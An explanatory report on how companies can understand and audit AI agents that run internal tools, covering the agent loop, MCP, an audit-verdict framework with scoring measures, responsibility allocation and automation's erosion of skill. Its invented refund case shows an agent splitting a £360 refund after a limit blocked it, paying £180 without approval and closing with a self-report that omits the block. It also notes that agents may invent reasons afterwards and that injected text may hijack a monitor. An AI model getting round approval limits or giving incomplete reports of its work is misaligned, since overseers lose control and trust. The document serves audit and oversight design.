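# AI agents that choose and run a company's internal tools: how well people can understand and audit what they do

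## What an agent layer over company tools does

An agent layer is a language-model system that a company places between its employees and the software they already use. An employee states a goal in ordinary language, and the system, instead of the employee, chooses which of the software's functions to run, runs them and reports back. The billing system, customer database, ticket queue and mail server stay in place, and people can usually still operate them by hand.

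Vendors use the word "agent" loosely. Anthropic's engineering guide *Building effective agents* reserves it for systems in which the model directs its own process and tool use. It uses "workflow" for systems in which models and tools run "through predefined code paths". The guide describes customer support as a natural fit for agents, which can issue refunds and update tickets. Governments are more cautious. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

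### One run, step by step

A language model only produces text. Ordinary code around the model, called the harness, assembles its prompts, runs tools and keeps the history. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in enough detail to follow a run from start to finish. An agent that issues refunds goes through the same loop with different tools.

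The harness first builds a prompt from standing instructions, a description of the setting, the user's message and a list of tools. A tool is a function that the agent may call, such as a database query, a refund command or an email sender. The list gives each tool's name, a short description and a specification of its arguments. The model then returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a named tool with given arguments. If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message, possibly after hundreds of tool calls for a single request.

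That closing message is the agent's self-report. Bolin's example is "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The model generates it like all its other output, by continuing the text in its prompt. In the loop Bolin describes, no ordinary code checks the message against the tool calls before the user reads it.

The prompt is a poor record of the run. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can process at once, so when a conversation grows past a set threshold, Codex replaces the text so far with a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted. This is called compaction. To check later what the agent did, a company therefore needs an action log, a record of tool calls and results that the harness, not the model, writes. "Trace" is a broader term for everything the system shows or stores about a run: plan, steps, tool calls, results, summaries and screenshots.

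Codex works on code, and much of the evidence on agents comes from coding. The same loop works easily for billing or ticketing, but with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's guide cites automated tests as a main reason agents do well at programming, but a refund has no test suite, and nobody can recall an email that the customer has read.

### What the Model Context Protocol standardises

Each company has its own mix of software, and developers once had to write a separate connector for every pairing of an AI application with a system. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, replaces these connectors with one common format. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), the protocol's software kits now get more than 400 million downloads a month, four times as many as at the start of the year. Downloads are a loose measure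 of use, since automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly, but use is clearly growing.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* lists three participants. The host is the AI application, including its harness. A server is a program that offers tools, such as one that provides access to the billing system. A client is the component inside the host that communicates with one server. Tool use relies mainly on two messages. The client sends `tools/list` to get the names, descriptions and argument specifications of a server's tools, and the host passes these to the model. The client sends `tools/call` with the tool name and arguments the model has chosen, and the server returns a result.

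Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, recommends that the host pass execution errors, such as a date out of range, back to the model so that it can correct the arguments and try again. Retries are therefore a normal part of a run. The same document describes tools as "model-controlled". It recommends but does not require that a person always be able to deny a call, and it leaves the form of interaction to whoever builds the application.

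Only the host can hold the full record needed to reconstruct a run later, if its builders have chosen to store it. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host keeps the full conversation and each server receives only what it needs. A billing server, for example, gets an order to refund a charge, but not the employee's words or the customer record that the model read beforehand. The protocol has not kept sessions since July 2026, so a server cannot rely on the connection to tell which calls belong together. The Model Context Protocol changelog (2026) also marks the protocol's logging feature for removal, in favour of general-purpose logging.

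### An invented example: refunding duplicate charges

The following case is invented. An operations employee at a software company types: "Refund the duplicate charges on Halden Cycles' account and let them know." The agent has four tools: a customer-record search, a billing query, a refund command and an email sender. The harness enforces one rule, that a team lead must approve any refund that would take a customer's confirmed refunds for the day above £200. It does so with an approval prompt, a request that a person allow an action before it runs. The harness writes this action log:

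| No. | Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:11 | Employee submits the request | Run opens |
| 2 | 10:02:15 | `crm_search`: "Halden Cycles" | One match, customer C-2207 |
| 3 | 10:02:19 | `billing_query`: C-2207, since 1 September | Five charges of £180: one on 2 September, two on 2 October, two on 2 November |
| 4 | 10:02:27 | `refund`: C-2207, £360 | Rule blocks the call: over £200, no approval |
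| 5 | 10:02:34 | `refund`: charge 7741 (2 October), £180 | No reply from the billing service before the time limit |
| 6 | 10:02:46 | `refund`: charge 7741, £180 (retry) | Success, refund R-901 |
| 7 | 10:02:53 | `refund`: charge 7802 (2 November), £180, with request for approval | Harness holds the call and prompts the team lead: "Refund £180 to Halden Cycles?" |
| 8 | 10:04:20 | Team lead approves | Harness releases the call |
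| 9 | 10:04:21 | `refund`: charge 7802, £180 | Success, refund R-902 |
| 10 | 10:04:29 | `email_send`: Halden Cycles' billing contact | Mail server accepts the message |
| 11 | 10:04:33 | Self-report: "I refunded both duplicate charges, £360 in total, and emailed the customer." | Run closes |

The agent's self-report is accurate about its tool results, but an employee who reads only that report will think the job went smoothly. The log shows that after the rule blocked a refund of £360, the agent split the sum and paid out £180 without anyone's approval. The team lead then approved the other £180 from a prompt that didn't mention the £180 already paid. The log doesn't record why the agent split the refund, so it may have been handling two charges one at a time, as a careful clerk might, or working around the limit.

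One call to the billing service timed out, and the agent tried again without checking whether the refund had gone through. The service may have paid the money the first time and lost the reply. If so, Halden Cycles has received two refunds totalling £540, unless the service refuses to refund the same charge twice. Someone would have to check the billing system's own ledger to find out.

### The same job by hand, by script and by agent

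An employee who does this work herself looks up the customer, reads the list of charges, finds the duplicates, refunds one, reaches the refund limit, calls the team lead and writes the email. She may make the same mistakes as the agent, but she chose each step, so she knows why she took it and can explain it if a colleague asks a week later.

A developer could also write a fixed script that finds charges with the same customer, amount and date, refunds the later one, queues anything above £200 for approval and sends a standard email. Anyone who reads code can check these steps before the script touches an account, and the same steps apply to every customer. But the script is rigid, so it will miss a duplicate that the bank posted a day late. It may well still be the better choice for a job this regular. In its guide, Anthropic recommends the simplest solution that works and describes predefined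 workflows as predictable for well-defined tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise ask organisations to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive work.

An agent chooses its steps at run time, and two identical requests may produce different steps. The six agencies attribute this to randomness in how the model generates text, differences in what else is in its context window, and changes in the surrounding systems. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, gives the example of an agent that completes all three of its action types on some attempts but only refunds the customer on others. In the Halden Cycles case, the customer would then get a refund but no email.

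*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much agents' behavior varies when they repeat a task. It ran six models ten times each on 19 office-style tasks, for 1,140 runs in all. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any difference had to come from the model. The paper scored every pair of runs from 0 to 1 on two measures. The first, similarity of tool sequence, falls as more insertions, deletions and substitutions are needed to turn one list of tool names into the other. It averaged 0.87. The second, the share of argument values that two runs have in common, averaged 0.69 overall and 0.52 on deliberately vague requests. The closing messages matched word for word in fewer than 5% of comparisons.

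Yagubyan regards variation in arguments as harmless because, unlike variation in the choice of tools, it did not predict failure. That is reasonable for his tasks, where the arguments differed mostly in search terms, date formats and the phrasing of messages. It is doubtful for billing, because the argument in a refund command is the amount, and none of his tools, which covered contacts, calendars, email, product data, weather, calculations and notes, paid out money. His models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are also well behind the current ones. Newer models may be more consistent, though Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from two years of releases and found that reliability, which they define to include consistency between runs, had improved far less than accuracy. They add that varying sequences of actions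 complicate compliance auditing. An auditor who has checked one refund run therefore cannot assume that the next one followed the same steps.

### Whose account the calls run under

Every tool call reaches the billing system under some account, and companies have two basic ways to arrange this. The agent can act with the permissions of the employee who made the request, so it can do only what she could do herself. Or it can act under a service account, a login that belongs to the software and is shared by all employees through the agent.

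NVIDIA's *Enterprise Tool Access Model* takes the user-based approach. The agent gets a subset of the employee's own permissions, and a separate proxy holds the passwords and keys so that they never enter the agent's process. A person also reviews write actions. The invented company has looser rules than this design, under which both refunds and the email to Halden Cycles would have needed a reviewer. Anthropic now lets a company authorise a connection to a system once, after which employees inherit access through the groups they already belong to. Employees don't have to set up the connection themselves, but they may have an agent with access to billing without having asked for it.

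A shared service account is simpler to run, but it weakens access control and audit records. If the account can refund any customer, then in effect so can every employee who can talk to the agent. Security specialists call this a confused deputy: a trusted program that someone with fewer rights can cause to act for them. The six agencies describe a procurement agent with broad access to finance and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can approve payments, and the audit logs look legitimate because the actions run under the trusted agent's identity.

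The billing system's history would list refund R-901 under the service account's name, which also appears on thousands of other entries. Only the harness's log would connect the refund to the employee. If the agent used the employee's permissions instead, the history would show that she refunded charge 7741, even though she never saw the charge or chose the amount. The agencies recommend that developers give each agent its own identity and keys. A record that named both the agent and the employee would be more accurate than one that named only one of them.

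### Seeing, understanding, auditing and answering for a run

Four terms recur in discussions of such systems, and people often use them as if they were interchangeable.

Comprehensibility, or legibility, is how well a person can work out what the agent did and why. It depends on both the reader and the record. Someone who knows billing could follow the eleven entries above in a minute or two but might give up on a log of three hundred.

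Observability is the ability to see a running system's internal events. A dashboard that shows each call to the refund tool, how long it took and any error gives the engineering team good observability. But the dashboard will be little help in a dispute a month later if it omits the refund amounts or the company deletes the data after a week.

A system is auditable if it produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence to reconstruct actions, check them against policy and assign responsibility. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines auditability formally and illustrates it with an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. The log records both actions, but not that a policy check blocked an earlier email, that the agent retried with modified content, or that a person approved the second attempt. Without those facts, an auditor cannot tell whether the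 agent complied with the policy or got round it. The Halden Cycles log would have the same gap if the harness did not record blocked calls and approvals. Without entries 4, 7 and 8, it would appear to show two routine refunds, each under the limit.

Accountability is the ability to determine whether someone or something broke a policy, and who or what was responsible. Nian and colleagues treat it as the goal and auditability as the condition for reaching it. Responsibility usually runs along a chain, which here goes from the employee through the agent and the refund command to the billing service, and includes the team lead who approved one of the two payments. Handing part of the job to a sub-agent adds another link, as does using a tool from an outside supplier.

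A company may be able to understand what an agent does but not audit it, or the reverse. An employee who watched a whole run on her screen may understand it perfectly, but if her company stored no record, it cannot prove what happened. A company with a complete and tamper-proof log of ten thousand runs may be able to reconstruct any of them and still employ nobody who knows how refunds now work. There are therefore two separate questions to ask about an agent layer: who understands the work once an agent chooses its steps, and who can establish afterwards what happened.

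## Conceptual analysis: what a record must contain for an audit to reach a verdict

An auditor who opens the Halden Cycles log a month later has to decide whether the agent broke the company's refund rule and who is accountable. Whether she can depends on what the harness stored. Proposals for what it should store have become more precise since 2023.

In that year OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* recommended giving users a ledger of the agent's actions. A ledger slows an agent down less than approval prompts do, so it can cover more actions. But people read it only afterwards, so OpenAI wanted the actions it covers to be easier to reverse than those that need approval. The paper also suggested showing users the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it acts. It warned that models do not always rely on this text, and that an agent asked later to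 justify itself will probably invent a reason. Our auditor would therefore learn little by asking the refund agent why it split the £360.

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, assessed three measures with regulators and investigators in mind as well as users. An agent identifier, attached to a message or request, shows the recipient that an agent sent it and may carry an "agent card" with details of the underlying model, its permissions and the people responsible. Real-time monitoring flags or stops bad behaviour as it happens and needs no stored record. Activity logs keep inputs and outputs for later investigation. Both the company that runs the agent and the provider of a tool can keep such logs. The company's log is better for understanding the agent's behaviour, and the provider's is better for understanding what the tool did. Chan and colleagues set no fixed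 level of detail for logs, but said it should rise with the risk of the activity.

A year later, *Governing AI Agents* (2025) pointed out that developers can design AI agents to document themselves automatically, which arguably makes their actions more legible than those of human agents. But it described visibility into AI agents as still limited. These works lack a test of whether a given log is good enough.

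### The five parts of a verdict

Nian and colleagues provide such a test. They start from the verdict an audit should reach and work back to the evidence it needs. They write the verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). Each of its five parts depends on a different property of the record, which they call a dimension.

| Part of the verdict | Dimension | Auditor's question | In the Halden Cycles case |
|---|---|---|---|
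| s, the action | Action recoverability | What happened? | Two refunds of £180 and an email |
| c, its context | Lifecycle coverage | In what circumstances? | A blocked refund of £360, a timeout, a retry and an approval |
| ν, comply or violate | Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | Whether a team lead approved the refund that took the total above £200 |
| r, the responsible party | Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The chain from employee to billing service, and the team lead |
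| σ, the guarantee on the record | Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Whether anyone could have edited the log since |

The framework covers only structural policies, meaning rules a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". It does not cover a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer, because applying that rule requires judgement.

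Each dimension has two measures. They compare the steps that a run really contained with what an auditor can recover from the record, using this notation:

- S_rel is the set of policy-relevant steps: tool calls, database queries, approvals, handovers to other agents and the like.
- F̂(s) is the set of fields about step s that the auditor can recover from all the log's entries taken together.
- S_cov is the set of policy-relevant steps for which she can recover at least one field.
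- F_obs(s) is the smallest set of fields that would let her reconstruct the step's outward effect.
- n( ) is the number of items in a set.

A lifecycle segment is an unbroken stretch of steps in the same phase, such as a retry or an approval. The recovered part of a responsibility chain starts from whatever carried out the step and ends at the first missing link.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Action coverage rate | n(S_cov) ÷ n(S_rel) |
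| Record fidelity | Average over S_cov of n(F_obs(s) ∩ F̂(s)) ÷ n(F_obs(s)) |
| Lifecycle phase coverage | Segments visible in the record ÷ all segments |
| Gap burden | Total length of the segments missing from the record, in steps or in time |
| Structural policy decidability rate | Policies that the record can settle either way ÷ all policies |
| Audit detection latency | Time when the record first reveals a violation − time of the violation |
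| Attribution completeness | Steps in S_rel with a fully recovered chain ÷ n(S_rel) |
| Attribution chain depth | Average over S_rel of the number of links recovered |
| Integrity strength | Level 0, 1, 2 or 3 |
| Verification cost | Time needed to verify the whole record |

The measures come in pairs because one alone can mislead. A log that lists every call by tool name but omits the arguments and results has perfect action coverage and almost no fidelity. If a record includes nine segments out of ten, the missing segment may contain one step or a thousand.

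At integrity level 0, anyone with access can edit an entry without leaving a trace. A level 1 record is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, a hash (a short fingerprint computed from an entry's content) links each entry to the previous one, so changing an entry breaks the links after it. Level 3 adds digital signatures, which outsiders can verify without relying on the company's system.

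Even level 3 protects an entry only after the harness writes it, so a false or incomplete entry can carry a valid signature. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) also proposes hash-chained records, but its guarantees exclude a compromised harness and an operator who can rewrite the store. The second exclusion matters in a dispute between a customer and the company that runs the agent, because the company is the operator.

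A run counts as auditable if seven of the measures reach thresholds that the company sets for itself. The other three, detection latency, chain depth and verification cost, describe how good or how laborious an audit would be but do not affect the result. Nian and colleagues say they have no guidance on where to set the thresholds. One of their conventions is also generous to companies that have never written any policies, because it gives them a decidability rate of 1, the full score for checkability.

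### Scoring the refund log

Nine of the eleven entries in the Halden Cycles log are policy-relevant. The other two are the employee's request and the agent's self-report. For simplicity, suppose each policy-relevant entry needs three fields: the action with its full arguments, the time and the outcome. Seven entries have all three, and two each lack one field. The entry for the first refund attempt lacks the outcome, because the billing service never replied, and the entry for the email lacks the message text. Record fidelity is therefore (7 × 1 + 2 × ⅔) ÷ 9, or 0.93.

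Suppose also that the company has four policies:

1. A team lead must approve any refund that takes a customer's confirmed refunds for the day above £200.
2. The agent must query a customer's charges before it refunds one.
3. Nobody may refund the same charge twice.
4. No email to a customer may contain a full card number.

An auditor can use the log to check compliance with the first two policies. If Halden Cycles had no other refunds that day, the agent complied with both, since the rule counts only confirmed refunds and a team lead approved the one that crossed the limit. The auditor can't tell whether the agent complied with the third policy without knowing the outcome of the first attempt, or with the fourth without the text of the email.

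A second column shows the scores for a harness that does not record blocked calls or approvals, so entries 4, 7 and 8 are missing. The run has eight segments: request, look-up, blocked attempt, first refund, retry, approval, second refund with email, and report.

| Measure | Full log | Log without blocked calls and approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Action coverage rate | 9 ÷ 9 = 1 | 6 ÷ 9 = 0.67 |
| Record fidelity | 0.93 | 0.89 |
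| Lifecycle phase coverage | 8 ÷ 8 = 1 | 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 |
| Gap burden | 0 steps | 3 steps |
| Share of policies decidable | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 |

Fidelity hardly falls, because it averages only over the steps in the log. The formula also gives every field equal weight, so the score is still 0.93 even though the record lacks the two fields Halden Cycles would ask about first: whether the company paid twice and what it told the customer.

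Computing these scores also requires knowing what really happened. We know the run had nine relevant steps because we invented it. An auditor with only the thinner log would see six and no sign of the other three, so she would calculate perfect coverage. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this problem for lifecycle phases. Their measure cannot distinguish a phase that did not occur from one that the harness did not record, so they suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase. A company could compute the scores in a test with a known sequence of steps, or by comparing its log with an independent source such as the billing ledger.

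### How one missing field defeats a whole class of checks

An auditor cannot tell from the thinner log whether the approval rule was followed, and recording more runs in the same format would not help. Nian and colleagues state the general proposition that a policy is undecidable if, for every step that could supply evidence about it, the auditor cannot recover one of the fields the policy requires.

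To decide whether a policy was followed, the auditor needs every required field to appear somewhere in the evidence. The evidence consists of all the fields recovered from the individual steps, so if a required field is missing from every step, the auditor cannot reach a verdict. Adding a million more entries in the same format would not help, because they would lack the field too.

For example, if the log format has an approval field and the field is empty, the auditor can conclude that nobody approved the refund and the agent broke the rule. Without that field, she can't tell whether anyone approved it. The company decides whether to include the field when it designs the log, probably long before any dispute.

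Nian and colleagues say that the result is not deep, and it is slightly too strong for rules with conditions. The proposition treats the required fields as fixed, but they depend on the case. If a customer received a single refund of £50, well below the £200 limit, an auditor can find that the agent complied even if the record has no approval field. The proposition holds in full for cases in which the rule applied, which are the ones that matter most.

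Real logs have this gap. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study by Kekatos and colleagues that replayed existing agent runs through a monitor that checked rules about sequences of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. For rules that depended on earlier events, the monitor could do little more than flag risky types of action. It caught most attack chains but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. These logs came from benchmarks. A company's system would normally record at least the time of each call, but it may not record approvals, which people often give by email or chat, outside the harness.

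### What each stage can see

A company can gather evidence before it deploys an agent, while the agent runs, or afterwards. Nian and colleagues call the mechanisms for these three stages detect, enforce and recover, and argue that each has access to something the others lack.

Inspection before deployment covers code, settings and the origin of add-ons. An inspector could notice that the refund tool writes no structured log, or that the approval prompt leaves out earlier refunds to the same customer. These defects are easy to fix at that point. But the agent chooses its steps at run time, so the inspector cannot know that it will split a refund.

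Mediation during a run means that ordinary code intercepts each call before it takes effect, checks it against the rules, asks a person if necessary and records the decision. This is the only point at which a company can observe an action, stop it and write protected evidence of it at the same time. The record covers only what passes through the intercepting system, called the harness. It can show that the harness sent a refund order at 10:02:34, but not whether the billing service paid the refund. It may also identify the agent that made a call but not the person or other agent that set the task.

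An auditor can reconstruct events across such boundaries afterwards. For example, she can compare the harness's log with the billing ledger and the mail server's archive to find out whether Halden Cycles received £360 or £540. She cannot recover a field that no system captured and that left no trace elsewhere. She also cannot restore the log's integrity after the fact, because a signature added today proves only that nobody has changed the log since it was signed.

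The three stages are not equally valuable. Nian and colleagues judge that mediation directly supports every dimension except attribution, while inspection supports each of them at most partially. A company that can do only one stage well should therefore choose mediation, which happens at run time. Their evidence comes from separate tests of their own tools: a scan that found 617 security flaws in six open-source projects, an approval gate called Aegis, and a method of recovering authorship without logs. They have not fully audited any one system, and they examined no commercial deployments. Their running example, an agent that reads customer records and sends an email, resembles ordinary office work, but the framework has not been tested on a real billing or ticketing system.

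### Whether five dimensions are enough

Nian and colleagues claim that an audit needs these five properties and no others. They make a good case that it needs all five. For example, a record can show every action but omit the retries, or support every check but still be editable.

The case against a sixth is weaker. They consider three candidates, including timeliness, which they argue is already covered by audit detection latency. But latency is one of the measures that do not affect the result, so a record that reveals a violation after two years passes as easily as one that reveals it within an hour.

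They treat privacy as a constraint on how a company collects and keeps evidence, not as part of auditability. That is reasonable, but an auditor can't tell whether an agent followed the email policy unless the company keeps the text of its emails, which contain personal data. Chan and colleagues would limit what a company collects according to the risk of the agent's activities, and they add that limiting access can also help. An investigator might be given summary statistics, records without names, or full records, and might have to justify each request. Limits on access protect customers from curious readers, but not from a thief who steals all the records.

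The third candidate is interpretability, which Nian and colleagues say record fidelity largely captures. Fidelity measures whether the necessary fields are present, not whether anyone can understand them.

The five-part verdict may also omit reasons. According to Shah and Kathrotia, an operator must be able to establish afterwards why an agent took an action and which input caused it, but the verdict has no separate place for either. In the Halden Cycles case, the verdict on the approval rule is "comply" whether the agent split the refund innocently or to get round the limit. The reason could be recorded under context, but then the number of dimensions depends on how much each one covers. Nian and colleagues derive the number five from a verdict they wrote with five parts, and they concede that they have no formal proof that the list is complete. It is better understood as a minimum.

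### Whether a complete record is an understandable one

Policy checkability requires that a program can reach the verdict, so a run can pass every threshold without a person reading or understanding its log.

*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) separates these matters. The survey lists six aims of transparency, including auditability, usefulness (people can act on an explanation) and faithfulness (the explanation reflects the computation that actually took place). It also distinguishes interpretability, which gives developers and auditors insight into a system's internal workings, from explainability, which gives users a reason they can follow. The employee who asked for the refunds needs explainability. She could learn from a complete log how the agent reached its result, but not necessarily why, or what she should now do about a possible overpayment.

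A more complete record may even be harder to understand. A harness scores higher when it stores more fields about more steps, but each addition lengthens the log. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a run with a thousand recorded events would produce about half a megabyte of audit records, roughly as many characters as a novel, and much of it would be hashes and labels. In 2023, OpenAI warned that agents' reasoning might become too long for users to follow, and suggested using a second AI system to monitor the first. It also warned that malicious text that hijacks the agent may hijack the monitor too when the monitor reads it.

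Raza and colleagues propose a Minimal Explanation Packet, which contains a summary of the plan, the inputs and outputs of tools, hashes of the evidence, and the results of policy and fairness checks. A reader could start with the summary and turn to the tool results if something looked wrong. The design is sensible, but they have not tested it with users. If the model writes the summary, the reader again starts with the model's own account of what it did.

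### Objections, and a card for disclosure

Nian and colleagues argue that observability is not enough, because a dashboard may show prompts and tool names but omit approvals, the caller's identity and any protection against editing. They also compared eleven earlier works with their framework and found that none covered all five of its dimensions. Integrity and lifecycle coverage were the most neglected. These gaps in existing tools may not be permanent, since a vendor could, for example, add an approval field to a dashboard.

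A second objection is that blocking harmful actions matters more than auditing them. But an audit still needs an explanation for each blocked action, a trace of each allowed one, and a source for each human override. The refund example supports this, because only the blocked call shows that the agent split the refund.

Nian and colleagues point out that many failures come from tools, outside services, updates and human approvals. This is their most convincing answer to those who expect better-behaved models to make audits less important. Even with a perfectly behaved model, the billing service would have timed out, and the company would still have needed to know whether it had paid twice.

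The last objection is that such records add too much overhead and intrude too far on privacy. Nian and colleagues suggest recording selectively, redacting, encrypting, or keeping hashes instead of content. Their overhead figures are encouraging, but their answer on privacy is incomplete. By their own proposition, redacting a field makes every policy that needs it undecidable. They acknowledge that they have not established which methods keep enough detail for an audit while satisfying data-minimisation rules such as those in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

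For immediate use they propose an Auditability Card of six questions. They would like research papers, benchmarks, agent frameworks and marketplaces for add-ons to adopt it. A company could equally put the questions to a vendor before buying. The agent card that Chan and colleagues described identifies an agent and the people behind it, whereas this card describes the evidence that the agent leaves. For the invented refund agent it might read as follows, if we assume that the harness stores login names and keeps its log in an ordinary database:

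| Question | Answer for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | All tool calls, with time and result, but not the text of emails |
| Which phases does it cover? | Look-ups, blocked calls, retries and approvals |
| Which policies can a program check? | Approval limits and the order of steps, but not double refunds or the content of emails |
| What responsibility chain is available? | Employee, agent and tool, plus the team lead for approved refunds |
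| What protects the record from changes? | Nothing (level 0) |
| What happens if logs are missing? | The billing ledger and mail archive show payments and messages, but not who asked for them |

A buyer could learn a good deal from such a card in a minute. But the vendor fills it in, and the proposal doesn't require anyone to check the answers.

### Whether responsibility can always be divided

A recovered chain identifies who and what took part in an action. It does not say how much of the blame each should bear, and Shah and Kathrotia warn that tracing a failure to a technical step is different from allocating legal or organisational responsibility. They cite a theorem according to which, beyond a certain level of autonomy, no method of allocation can be satisfactory. The theorem comes from Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*. They model people and AI agents as participants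 in a network of causes and set four requirements for dividing responsibility for an outcome:

- Only participants who causally affected the outcome bear any responsibility.
- Nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could have foreseen the outcome when they acted.
- At least one participant bears more than a trivial share.
- The shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies only where influence runs in a loop that includes both a person and an AI agent, for example when an agent adapts to a reviewer's responses. It also makes three assumptions. The first is that each agent's behaviour is a mixture of what a person would have wanted and a policy of its own that draws on private information. The second is that a participant can foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if it affects that outcome. The third is that the mutual adjustments in every loop settle into a single stable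 state.

Autonomy here is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is the probability that the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve. The second is the share of the uncertainty in the agent's beliefs that remains once the supervisor's beliefs are known. Let Λ be the lowest autonomy among the agents in these loops, and let n be the number of participants in the smallest loop.

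Some outcomes depend only on the participants in the loop, so by the first requirement only they can be responsible. None of them can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, so by the second requirement their shares add up to at most n(1 − Λ). The last requirement is that the shares total 1, which is impossible once Λ exceeds 1 − 1/n. This threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two and about 0.67 for a loop of three. If three participants have a Λ of 0.7, at least 10% of the responsibility belongs to nobody. The contradiction does not depend on the requirement of a non-trivial share.

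Tibebu and Shemtaga add that no audit can remove the problem while autonomy stays fixed. This is true largely by definition, because a tool that helps a supervisor predict the agent lowers the second of the two numbers, which they count as a reduction in autonomy.

The refund agent is far below the threshold. It asks the team lead and acts on the answer, which makes a loop of two, so Λ would have to exceed 0.5 to cross it. The agent would then act outside what its supervisor would approve more than half the time, and a company would surely withdraw it long before that.

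A deeper problem is that the requirements conflict even without AI. Imagine a clerk who knows that a faulty billing system pays 30% of refunds twice. She issues a refund anyway, and the system pays it twice. Nobody else contributed, but she foresaw the outcome with a probability of only 0.3, so she may bear at most 30% of the responsibility, and the other 70% belongs to nobody. Tibebu and Shemtaga prove that a fair division always exists below the threshold, but they exclude such cases by assuming that the participants' probabilities of foresight add up to at least 1. The conflict therefore comes mainly from capping responsibility at foresight, which the law does not generally do. As they note, courts can hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of an indivisible harm. Their experiments on 3,000 simulated systems confirm that the formulas behave as derived, but do not show whether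 the formulas describe any real organisation.

The first step is doubtful for a company, too. It limits responsibility to those inside the loop, but the manager who set the £200 limit and the developer who designed the approval prompt also affected what the agent and the team lead did. An employer or a court would want to question both the manager and the developer.

Nian and colleagues' framework needs only the chain, not percentages, and a log can provide the chain whether or not the theorem holds. The company should decide in its own rules, before the agent issues its first refund, whether a team lead who approved £180 is responsible for a total of £360 when the prompt did not mention the first payment.

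## Interviews and practitioner accounts: who still understands the workflow

A responsibility chain lists everyone who took part in the Halden Cycles refunds, but it doesn't show whether any of them understands how refunds now work. When an employee processed refunds by hand, she knew most of this herself. Once an agent chooses the steps, the knowledge is split among several people, and there may be parts that nobody knows.

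### What five people know about a refund

Understanding a workflow involves three kinds of knowledge. The first is how each tool works, such as what the billing service does if it receives the same refund order twice. The second is which steps a particular run contained. The third is the reasons for the company's rules and for those steps, such as why the company has a £200 limit and why the run contained two refunds of £180 instead of one of £360.

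The following comparison is analysis of the invented case, not a research finding.

| Person | When an employee does the refund by hand | When the agent does it |
|---|---|---|
| Requester (the operations employee) | How to use each system, every step, and her reason for it | Her goal and the agent's self-report |
| Owner of a tool (the billing administrator) | How billing behaves, and whom to ask about an entry | How billing behaves, but the person named on an entry may be unable to explain it |
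| Owner of the process (the manager who set the £200 limit) | The procedure, the reasons for it, and the odd cases that staff bring to her | The rules and the reasons for them, but not the agent's route or the odd cases it meets |
| Builder of the agent | Nothing, since there is no agent | The agent's instructions, tools and limits, but not its steps in a given run without reading the log, and perhaps little about billing |
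| Auditor | Entries in each system, and a clerk who can explain them | Possibly a full list of steps, but nobody who chose them |

When an agent takes over a clerk's work, the company may know more about which steps were taken. A clerk leaves no record of her searches or of a refund she started and abandoned, while a good log of the agent's actions includes both. The greatest loss is in understanding why the steps were taken. The clerk could explain her own steps, but an agent asked afterwards may invent its reasons, as OpenAI warned.

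The possible double payment shows what happens when knowledge is split this way. The requester has read a report that the job went smoothly. The billing administrator knows whether the service rejects duplicate refunds, but not that the agent sent one order twice. The builder knows that the agent retries after a timeout, but may never have asked how the billing service handles a repeated order. The manager knows that nobody may refund a charge twice, but doesn't know that timeouts occur. A clerk whose screen froze would probably have checked the account before submitting the refund again.

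TechTarget's *AI agents can speed up work without simplifying it*, a trade-press analysis, makes a similar point about whole companies. The user may see a single button, while a process that took a person ten steps now takes fifty underneath (the numbers are illustrative). The company still has to know which systems the agent touched and who owns the result. The article's remark about approvals applies directly to the team lead. A checkpoint can stop a process for review, but the reviewer must know what she is approving.

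### Bainbridge's argument: automation removes practice

The requester can still do a refund by hand this year, but she may not be able to in five years. This is an old concern in the study of automation. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate what they can and leave a human operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. To take over, the operator must know how the plant behaves. People acquire this kind of knowledge only through practice and feedback, and recall it efficiently only if they use it often, but automation takes away that practice.

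The effect may take years to appear. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on supervisors who had once run them manually, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. Likewise, an employee who joins the operations team next year may only ever type requests to the agent.

Watching an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An operator also cannot check a computer's decisions in real time if it decides faster than she can and takes more into account. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". If she can't follow the computer's methods, she also can't trace its decisions back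 to the point where she disagrees.

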